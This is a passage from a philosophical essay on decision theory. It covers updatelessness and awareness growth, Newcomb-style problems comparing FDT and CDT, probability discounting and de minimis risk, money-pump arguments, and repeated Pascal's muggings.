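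Demski also mentions a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor that hypotheses should bargain over a policy. A hypothesis like Lizard World, which demands a great deal from the others, might then get little influence. But bargaining doesn't obviously support paying Omega either. The tails branch loses $100 and the heads branch has nothing to offer it in return, so the tails branch would have no reason to agree unless the payment were part of a larger deal.

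### Thinking of Nomega too late

An agent may also resolve to pay Omega before it has occurred to her that Nomega is possible. At that point she has no opinion about Nomega at all, not even that it is improbable. Philosophers call the change when she first thinks of it *awareness growth*. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that there is a well-developed account of how people should revise their probabilities when they get new evidence, but no satisfactory account for awareness growth.

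One proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, requires her to keep the probability ratios between the possibilities she had already considered. If heads and tails were equally likely before she thought of Nomega, they remain equally likely afterwards. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give Nomega. It allows Omega's probability to fall from 1 to 0.9, in which case she should pay, or to 0.5, in which case she should refuse.

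Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), ask what such an agent should do about plans she has already made. They worry that AI systems might hurry into commitments before thinking of everything relevant. A *closed-minded* agent sticks to her plan. An *open-minded* agent works out the prior she should have had at the start, given every possibility she can now conceive of, and follows the best policy under that prior from then on. She doesn't update this prior on what she has observed since, so she remains updateless in other respects.

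The main example is a game of Chicken, in which Alice and a predictor drive towards each other and each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. The predictor predicts Alice's policy and then moves first. Alice loses 10 if they both dare and crash, 1 if only the predictor dares, and nothing if only she dares. A normal predictor swerves if he expects her to dare whatever he does, so she plans to dare.

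Alice then sees the predictor dare. It occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and dare regardless of what they predict. She now thinks she should have given a crazy predictor some prior probability c. Always daring has an expected loss of 10 × c, while swerving whenever the predictor dares has a certain loss of 1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above one tenth. If she sets her new prior by the principle of indifference, for instance, c is one half.

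A normal predictor can exploit this. He knows that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares and she loses 1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have lost nothing. She could revise her plans only when nobody could exploit her for it, but then she would dare here, and crash if the predictor really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid such exploitation and also follow the policy that is best ex ante by her revised prior. They prefer that she follow that policy, and accept that she will sometimes be exploited.

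An open-minded agent facing Omega may abandon her plan to pay when she thinks of Nomega and return to it when she thinks of Yes-mega. This is better than refusing to think about either. But it gives power to whoever suggests new possibilities to her, as the Mugger did with Pascal. Someone who wants her to refuse only has to mention Nomega and change the subject before she thinks of Yes-mega.

The name now covers a wider range of proposals. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an entry Demski edited in May 2026, applies the name to attempts to let an agent change some of her probabilities without fully updating on her evidence. Eventual Learning fits that description even though it doesn't require the agent to think of anything new.

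### Fair and unfair problems

Comparisons of whole decision theories show the same pattern of opposites. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), considers the suggestion that people should commit in advance to taking only one box, in case they ever face Newcomb's problem. One-boxers would do better in that problem, but he holds that one-boxers and two-boxers would fare differently in other situations too.

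In Schwarz's *Newcomb's Revenge*, a person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, as in Newcomb's original problem. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she found that the person would take both boxes in the original problem, and otherwise left it empty. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge. People who would take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think the Revenge more far-fetched than the original, so nobody can say which disposition is more profitable without more information about the world.

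The demon corresponds to Nomega, and Newcomb's predictor to Omega. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a July 2026 post defending FDT against Bentham's Bulldog, supplies the equivalent of Yes-mega in *Newcomb's Apology*. There, the predictor fills the opaque box for people who would take only one box in the original problem. The post also includes two predictors who ignore behaviour and give $1,000,000 to followers of a particular theory. It compares the winnings as follows.

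| Problem | Follower of FDT | Follower of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| A predictor rewards CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| A predictor rewards FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If the Revenge and the Apology have equal weight, each theory earns the same total from them. The last two problems cancel in the same way, leaving only Newcomb's problem, in which FDT does better. If only the first three problems are counted, FDT earns more in total as long as the weight of the Revenge exceeds that of the Apology by less than 0.999 times the weight of Newcomb's problem.

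The post's preferred approach is to exclude the other four problems as unfair. In a fair problem, a predictor can simulate what agents do but can't see which theory they follow, and the agents know in advance what kinds of simulation they might be in. The Revenge becomes harmless under these rules. A follower of FDT who knows that the demon may be simulating her takes both boxes in the simulated Newcomb's problem and again in the Revenge, and leaves with $1,001,000. She gets only $1,000 if her simulated self wrongly thinks it is facing the original problem. If problems can include such deception, any theory can lose. For example, if an agent is told that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, but the payoffs are actually swapped, a theory that always recommends the opposite of CDT would win.

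A commenter objected that the simulation would be a poor guide to her behaviour in Newcomb's problem if she knew about the Revenge. The reply was that her answer to Newcomb's problem does depend on what else might happen. For example, a small Newcomb's problem might have $1 in the transparent box and a possible $1,000 in the other, while a revenge problem pays $1 billion to people who would take both boxes in the small one. If she considers the two problems equally likely, she should take both boxes in the small one. She should take only one box there if the small problem is at least about a million times as likely as the revenge. A follower of FDT therefore can't say what she would do in one problem until she knows which others she might face and how likely each is.

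This helps explain the results in the table, but accepting it means accepting much of what Schwarz said. If the answer depends on the mix of problems, so does FDT's advantage. A reader of his post argued that the mix in real life favours one-boxers, because people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust and reward those who wouldn't abuse that trust, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that people in such situations also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. Once their utilities include these things, the situations may no longer resemble Newcomb's problem.

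Evidence of this kind is more useful than symmetry for choosing between real dispositions. It could also help with Omega, although it doesn't clearly favour paying. Employers and lenders are a little like Omega, because they reward people who keep promises even when doing so hurts them. But a bank might also act a little like Nomega and refuse to trust customers who would give $100 to a stranger because of a story about a coin toss.

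Critics of FDT also reject the line between fair and unfair problems. Bentham's Bulldog argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair in exactly the same way as a problem that rewards people for being two-boxers, because the contents of a box depend on how people would decide. One commenter on the July post argued in causal terms that the predictor punishes people for choosing the act that is most useful once the boxes are in place, so a follower of CDT could reasonably call the problem unfair. On this view, the prisoner's dilemma is still fair.

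In Newcomb's problem, the reward depends on what the person does in that problem, and anyone who knows the rules can get it by taking one box, whereas in the Revenge it depends on what she would do somewhere else. If a predictor openly filled the opaque box for people who take both boxes in the problem at hand, followers of FDT and CDT would both take them and win $1,001,000. This open and honest reversal of Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't favour CDT, just as a similar reversal of Omega gives nobody a reason to refuse Omega. Defenders of FDT therefore have a principled reason to treat the Revenge differently from Newcomb's problem.

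But it doesn't settle which theory is rational. Bentham's Bulldog points out that each theory does best by its own standard. FDT gets the most utility if we count everything that depends on the agent's decision procedure, CDT if we count only what her act causes, and EDT if we count whatever her act is evidence for. The July post uses an ex ante standard, adding up what followers of each theory win across problems before anyone knows which problem they will face. A follower of CDT can accept every figure in the table and still say that the two-boxer chose correctly from the boxes she was given.

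## Small risks ignored one at a time

Someone who can't say how probable Omega, Nomega or the Mugger is might leave all three out of her calculations because they are too unlikely to bother with. This is *probability discounting*, which means treating any probability below some threshold as zero and maximising expected value with what remains.

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities to solve a puzzle about the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^n dollars if this takes n tosses. Each extra toss halves the probability and doubles the prize, so every possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If the player ignores every probability below one in 100,000, only games of up to 16 tosses count, and playing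 is worth about $16.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports several proposed thresholds below which probabilities can be ignored. Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Bradley Monton (2019) argues that people ought to ignore tiny probabilities. His own threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks others may reasonably choose a different one. Nicholas J. J. Smith, who calls such probabilities "rationally negligible", holds that people may ignore them but don't have to.

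Under Monton's threshold, Bostrom's Pascal can keep his wallet, because he puts the chance that the Mugger will keep his promise at only one in 10 quadrillion, which is below the threshold. But if Pascal had put it at one in a quadrillion, he would still have to hand over his wallet for a large enough promise, which seems almost as absurd. A more basic problem is that the probability of an outcome can be below the threshold when an agent considers a single act but far above it when she considers her whole policy.

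### A short cut taken 15,000 times

Suppose a man can shorten his daily walk by crossing a railway line on foot rather than using a bridge. Each crossing has a one in a million chance of killing him and saves time worth $1 to him. If he values his life at $10 million, the risk has an expected cost of $10, so he should use the bridge. But if he ignores probabilities below one in 100,000, he treats that expected cost as zero and should cross the line.

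He has the same choice every day for 15,000 days, or about 41 years. If he always crosses, his chance of being killed is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^15,000 ≈ 0.0149,

or about 1.5 per cent, nearly 1,500 times his threshold. The policy saves him time worth at most $15,000 and has an expected cost of about $149,000. If he applies the threshold to each crossing, he should cross every day, but if he applies it to the policy, he should not.

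No predictor is involved here, and crossing on one day doesn't make the next day's crossing more dangerous. If he maximised expected value without a threshold, he would use the bridge whether he considered one day or all of them. The first section's proof that ex ante and interim evaluation agree relied on adding up expected values. With a threshold, he counts each day's one-in-a-million risk as zero, so his daily evaluations add up to zero even though the total risk over 15,000 crossings is about 1.5%.

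The same thing happens when the risks fall on different people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone celebrates by firing a gun into the air above a crowd. Each person enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. If everyone ignores the risk to themselves, firing the gun looks better for each of them than not firing it.

Risk analysts call a risk small enough to ignore *de minimis*. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the sure death of a person, or be unusable by ordinary people with limited information. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) describe a choice between applying the principle locally and applying it globally, with problems either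 way. Aven and Seif had defended the principle as useful in practice. It may well be useful to a regulator who has no time to study every hazard, but only as a way to save effort and not as a standard for what a fully informed person should do.

Kosonen reports that Monton and Smith answered a related objection from Yoaav Isaacs by saying that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The man at the railway would then have to count the 1.5 per cent risk. But by this standard, his best plan is to cross the tracks exactly ten times rather than use the bridge every day. Ten crossings save him $10, and their total risk is just under one in 100,000, which he can ignore.

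After ten crossings he will almost certainly still be alive, and ten more will be as safe as the first ten. If he considers only the risks ahead of him, he can keep allowing himself ten more until he has crossed 15,000 times. To stop, he has to count risks he has already survived. He is then in a similar position to the homeowner who buys insurance because of a report she didn't receive.

Evaluating choices together also makes the right choice depend on what strangers do. Kosonen imagines that an asteroid is heading for the Earth and that many operators each have a defence system. Using a system requires a small sacrifice and has a tiny chance of stopping the asteroid. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit, even though enough attempts would almost certainly have stopped it. The operators should therefore consider their joint chance of success. But then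 an operator should try if millions of distant colleagues have identical systems and do nothing if hers is the only one, although her own chance of stopping the asteroid is the same in both cases.

### A prize behind two doors

A probability can also rise above the threshold as events unfold. Suppose a woman has a free ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of winning $10,000. If she wins, she may swap the $10,000 for a one in 1,000 chance of $100 million. Her threshold is again one in 100,000.

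Before the first draw, her chance of winning the $100 million is one in a million, so she treats it as zero. If she wins the first draw, the chance rises to one in 1,000, and the swap has an expected value of $100,000. She will therefore give up the $10,000 for a chance at a prize she had left out of her plans. Her tastes haven't changed, and she has learned nothing about the second draw.

An acquaintance can profit from this. Before the first draw, he offers to cancel her right to swap if she pays him $5. She foresees that she will swap if she gets the chance, so she compares the following plans.

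| Plan | First draw lost | First won, second lost | Both won | Value with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket and refuse the swap | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10 |
| Pay $5 to cancel the swap | −$5 | $9,995 | $9,995 | $5 |
| Keep the ticket and accept the swap | $0 | $0 | $100 million | $0 |

She knows she won't carry out the first plan, and she prefers the second to the third, so she pays. Whatever happens in the draws, she ends up $5 poorer than if she had kept the ticket and refused the swap. Someone who maximised expected value would keep her $5, because accepting the swap is worth $100 to her before the first draw and is still her best choice if she wins that draw.

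This is a version of a *money pump* that Kosonen uses against discounting. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes the general strategy, which is to show that otherwise rational agents with certain preferences would pay for something they could have kept for free, even if they know in advance what choices they will face. The woman is vulnerable because her preferences violate *Independence*, an axiom of expected utility theory. If she prefers X to Y, the axiom requires her to prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided she gets the same thing otherwise. She prefers the second draw to $10,000, but prefers a one in 1,000 chance of $10,000 to the same chance of entering the second draw.

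A defender might say that the woman with the ticket never had the option of keeping it and refusing the swap, since she knew she would accept. Kosonen replies that this doesn't excuse her preferences, because they put the option out of reach. The reply seems right. A follower of CDT might also pay to bind herself before meeting Omega, but she would be buying a chance of $10,000. The woman with the ticket is only paying to stop herself from doing something she will later want to do.

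She could avoid paying by choosing myopically, but this can turn a discounter into a fanatic. In a case Kosonen calls *Discounter's Ruin*, the threshold is just below 1 per cent. The first offer is a 1 per cent chance of winning $10, and otherwise a loss of one cent. If she wins, she can stake the $10 on a 1 per cent chance of $10,000, then the $10,000 on a 1 per cent chance of $10 million, and so on. Each offer looks good on its own, so she accepts them all. With eight offers, her chance of winning all eight is 10^-16, the same as the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave the Mugger.

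Kosonen finds a similar reversal when agents ignore outcomes they know won't happen, rather than outcomes below a fixed probability. Suppose one lottery ticket pays a modest prize for guessing at least five numbers correctly, and another pays a great prize for guessing all seven. A man knows that he won't guess all seven but doesn't know that he won't guess five, so he values only the first ticket. If he learns that he has guessed at least five, he no longer knows that he hasn't guessed all seven, and he would swap the first ticket for the second. So he will pay beforehand to avoid being offered the swap.

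### More careful ways to ignore a probability

The simplest version of the rule, *naive discounting*, drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Its results depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. If a raffle is certain to award a woman a holiday on one of 200,000 dates, each date has a negligible probability, and she could ignore the holiday altogether. Kosonen proposes counting outcomes as the same when the agent values them equally.

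The rule can also treat a worse option as equally good. *Statewise dominance* requires an agent to prefer an option that is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* gives the example of an analyst ranking paints for a playground by their health risks. Two paints are identical except that one negligibly increases the risk of cancer. The analyst should obviously rank the other paint higher, but a rule that ignores the extra risk rates them equally.

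Under *lexical discounting*, the agent uses negligible probabilities only to break ties, which gives the right answer about the paint. It fails when the options don't tie. In Kosonen's example, probabilities below 3 per cent are negligible. The first option gives a 50 per cent chance of $10 and a 1 per cent chance of $100. The second is the same except that, in one case with a probability of 1 per cent, it pays $100 instead of $10. The second option can't do worse, but it has a smaller chance of $10, and its 2 per cent chance of $100 is still negligible. After dropping the $100 prizes and scaling up the remaining probabilities, the agent values the first option at about $5.05 and the second at $5, so it prefers the first.

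*Stochastic discounting* avoids this mistake by capping gains at the largest amount she has a non-negligible chance of equalling or exceeding. Here, she counts each $100 prize as $10, so both options are worth $5.10 and the tiebreaker favours the second. *Tail discounting* gets the same result by ignoring a small slice of probability at both the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes. These are the most plausible versions Kosonen considers, but both violate Independence, so a money pump still works against them.

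An agent could instead ignore improbable states of the world, whatever outcomes they lead to. Kosonen finds that the versions of this rule she examines either violate a dominance principle or lead to cyclic preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any way of picking out the problematic small probabilities leads either to such cycles or to fanatical verdicts as bad as those of the standard theory.

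Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that an agent who excludes a state also stops caring how likely it is or how bad it would be. The man at the railway line would see no benefit in a signal that made crossing a hundred times safer.

In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), Martin Smith (not the Smith mentioned earlier) tries to avoid the standard difficulties by identifying negligible risks by how abnormal it would be for them to materialise, rather than by their probability. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* objects that the problem with the paint remains, since the extra risk of cancer could be negligible in this sense too. Smith responds in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* and outlines some ways to modify the theory.

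### What it costs to keep to the plan

The woman with the ticket can protect herself by applying the threshold to her whole plan before the first draw and then sticking to it. She resolves to refuse the swap, so if she wins the first draw, she keeps the $10,000 and turns down a one in 1,000 chance of $100 million. Kosonen thinks a defender of discounting could accept this.

It is harder to accept when the plan ignores a loss. In another of her examples, the threshold is 2 per cent, to keep the numbers simple. An event has a 2 per cent chance. If it doesn't happen, the agent gets $1. If it does, the agent can either take nothing or gamble at even odds on winning $1 or losing $1 million.

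| Plan if the event happens | Event happens, gamble loses (1%) | Event happens, gamble wins (1%) | Event doesn't happen (98%) | Value with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | $0.99 |
| Take nothing | $0 | $0 | $1 | $0.98 |

The plan to gamble looks better by one cent because the 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million is negligible. If the event happens, the chance of losing rises to 50 per cent, and an agent who keeps to her plan still has to gamble. The size of the loss makes no difference, so she would have to do the same if it were $1 trillion. With a threshold of one in 100,000, she would make the same mistake if the event were rarer.

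This resembles Bomb, except that the Left policy had only a tiny expected loss before the prediction, while the plan to gamble has an expected loss of about $10,000 for an extra cent. Someone who defends taking the bomb because it was the best policy ex ante therefore has no reason to defend this gamble.

The problem also doesn't depend on whether she is resolute. If someone offered to lock in her choice before she knew whether the event had happened, she would lock in the gamble. She would be turning down free information to make sure she did something she would later regret. Kosonen notes that a defender could say that calling this irrational begs the question, since it amounts to saying that she shouldn't have preferred the plan. But it is hard to see why it would be reasonable to risk $1 million for an extra cent.

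Kosonen also considers less demanding rules, such as never paying for a plan one could keep for free. This rule would save the woman her $5. But if a seller offers an agent a similar trade at two prices, and the cheaper one leaves a tempting swap open, she may pay the higher price to rule out the swap, even though she could have paid the lower price and refused the swap. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, the published version of the argument, Kosonen (2024) concludes that the problem with Independence undermines discounting, and that much of the discussion applies to other theories that violate the axiom.

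### One mugger after another

Suppose that Bostrom's Pascal meets a new mugger every day for 80 years and pays them all. Each mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days and has a 10^-16 chance of being honest. Pascal loses one happy day with each payment, so he gives up 29,200 in total. The chance that at least one of the muggers is honest is about three in a trillion.

Making all 29,200 payments has an expected gain of about 2.9 million happy days, compared with 99 for making one. It is therefore better by expected value, even though it seems a disastrous way to live, much worse than giving away one wallet. If the muggers are independent and each payment costs the same, paying all of them is worthwhile exactly when paying one is. A real person would find each payment more painful as his money ran out, and he should stop once a wallet was worth more than 100 happy days to him. But this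 ordinary limit on spending doesn't show that the first payment was a mistake.

The series does undermine the long-run defence of maximising expected value, because Pascal would need to meet about 10 quadrillion muggers for that defence to apply, and the series has only 29,200. Zhao similarly argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value consistently when they consider the larger series to which a decision belongs. This argument is persuasive for insurance or medicine, but much less so for muggers.

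Kosonen makes the point with a dialogue called "Pascal's Hell". Satan offers to toss a heavily biased coin every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth, while heads means a thousand googolplex happy planets. Even if Pascal and his descendants accept all 20 million offers, the chance of getting heads at least once is one in a googolplex. Accepting every offer has a huge expected value but will almost certainly lead to a billion years of torture. Kosonen argues that if people should maximise expected value because it is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy overall, then by the same reasoning Pascal should refuse.

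This doesn't refute someone who has another reason for maximising expected value, such as the axioms of expected utility theory. He knew from the start that the muggers would almost certainly disappoint him, so he learns nothing new from a lifetime of disappointment.

A record of broken promises could show that Pascal's probability was too high for the Mugger's first offer, to repay ten times the contents of the wallet, which Pascal gave one chance in 1,000 of being honest. If 5,000 muggers made that offer and none repaid him, he should suspect his estimate, since the chance of such a result would be only about 0.7 per cent if the estimate were right. But if the probability is 10^-16, 29,200 broken promises are almost as certain as they would be if it were zero. Pascal could not live long enough to see a record that distinguished the two, so he would need some other reason to lower his probability.

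The record matters more if the same mugger keeps coming back. Suppose Pascal thinks that a being with the powers the Mugger claims would keep its word 999 times in 1,000. One broken promise should cut his probability that the Mugger is such a being by a factor of about 1,000, to 10^-19. A second promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days then has an expected value of only a tenth of a day, so he should refuse it. A policy of always paying is worse here than a single payment, because it ignores the evidence from the broken promise. The Mugger can still restore the original expected value by promising 1,000 times as many days.

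An agent who discounts small probabilities can't settle how to respond to a series of independent muggers until she decides whether to apply the threshold to each payment or to her whole policy. If she applies Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion to each payment, she can refuse every mugger, but the same method sends the man across the railway line 15,000 times. If she applies it to her whole policy, she can ignore the chance that one of five muggers is honest, which is just below the threshold. With six muggers, the chance is above it, and paying them all has an expected gain of 594 happy days. She could therefore end up paying a mugger she would refuse on his own, if he came with five others whose honesty she thought was independent of his.
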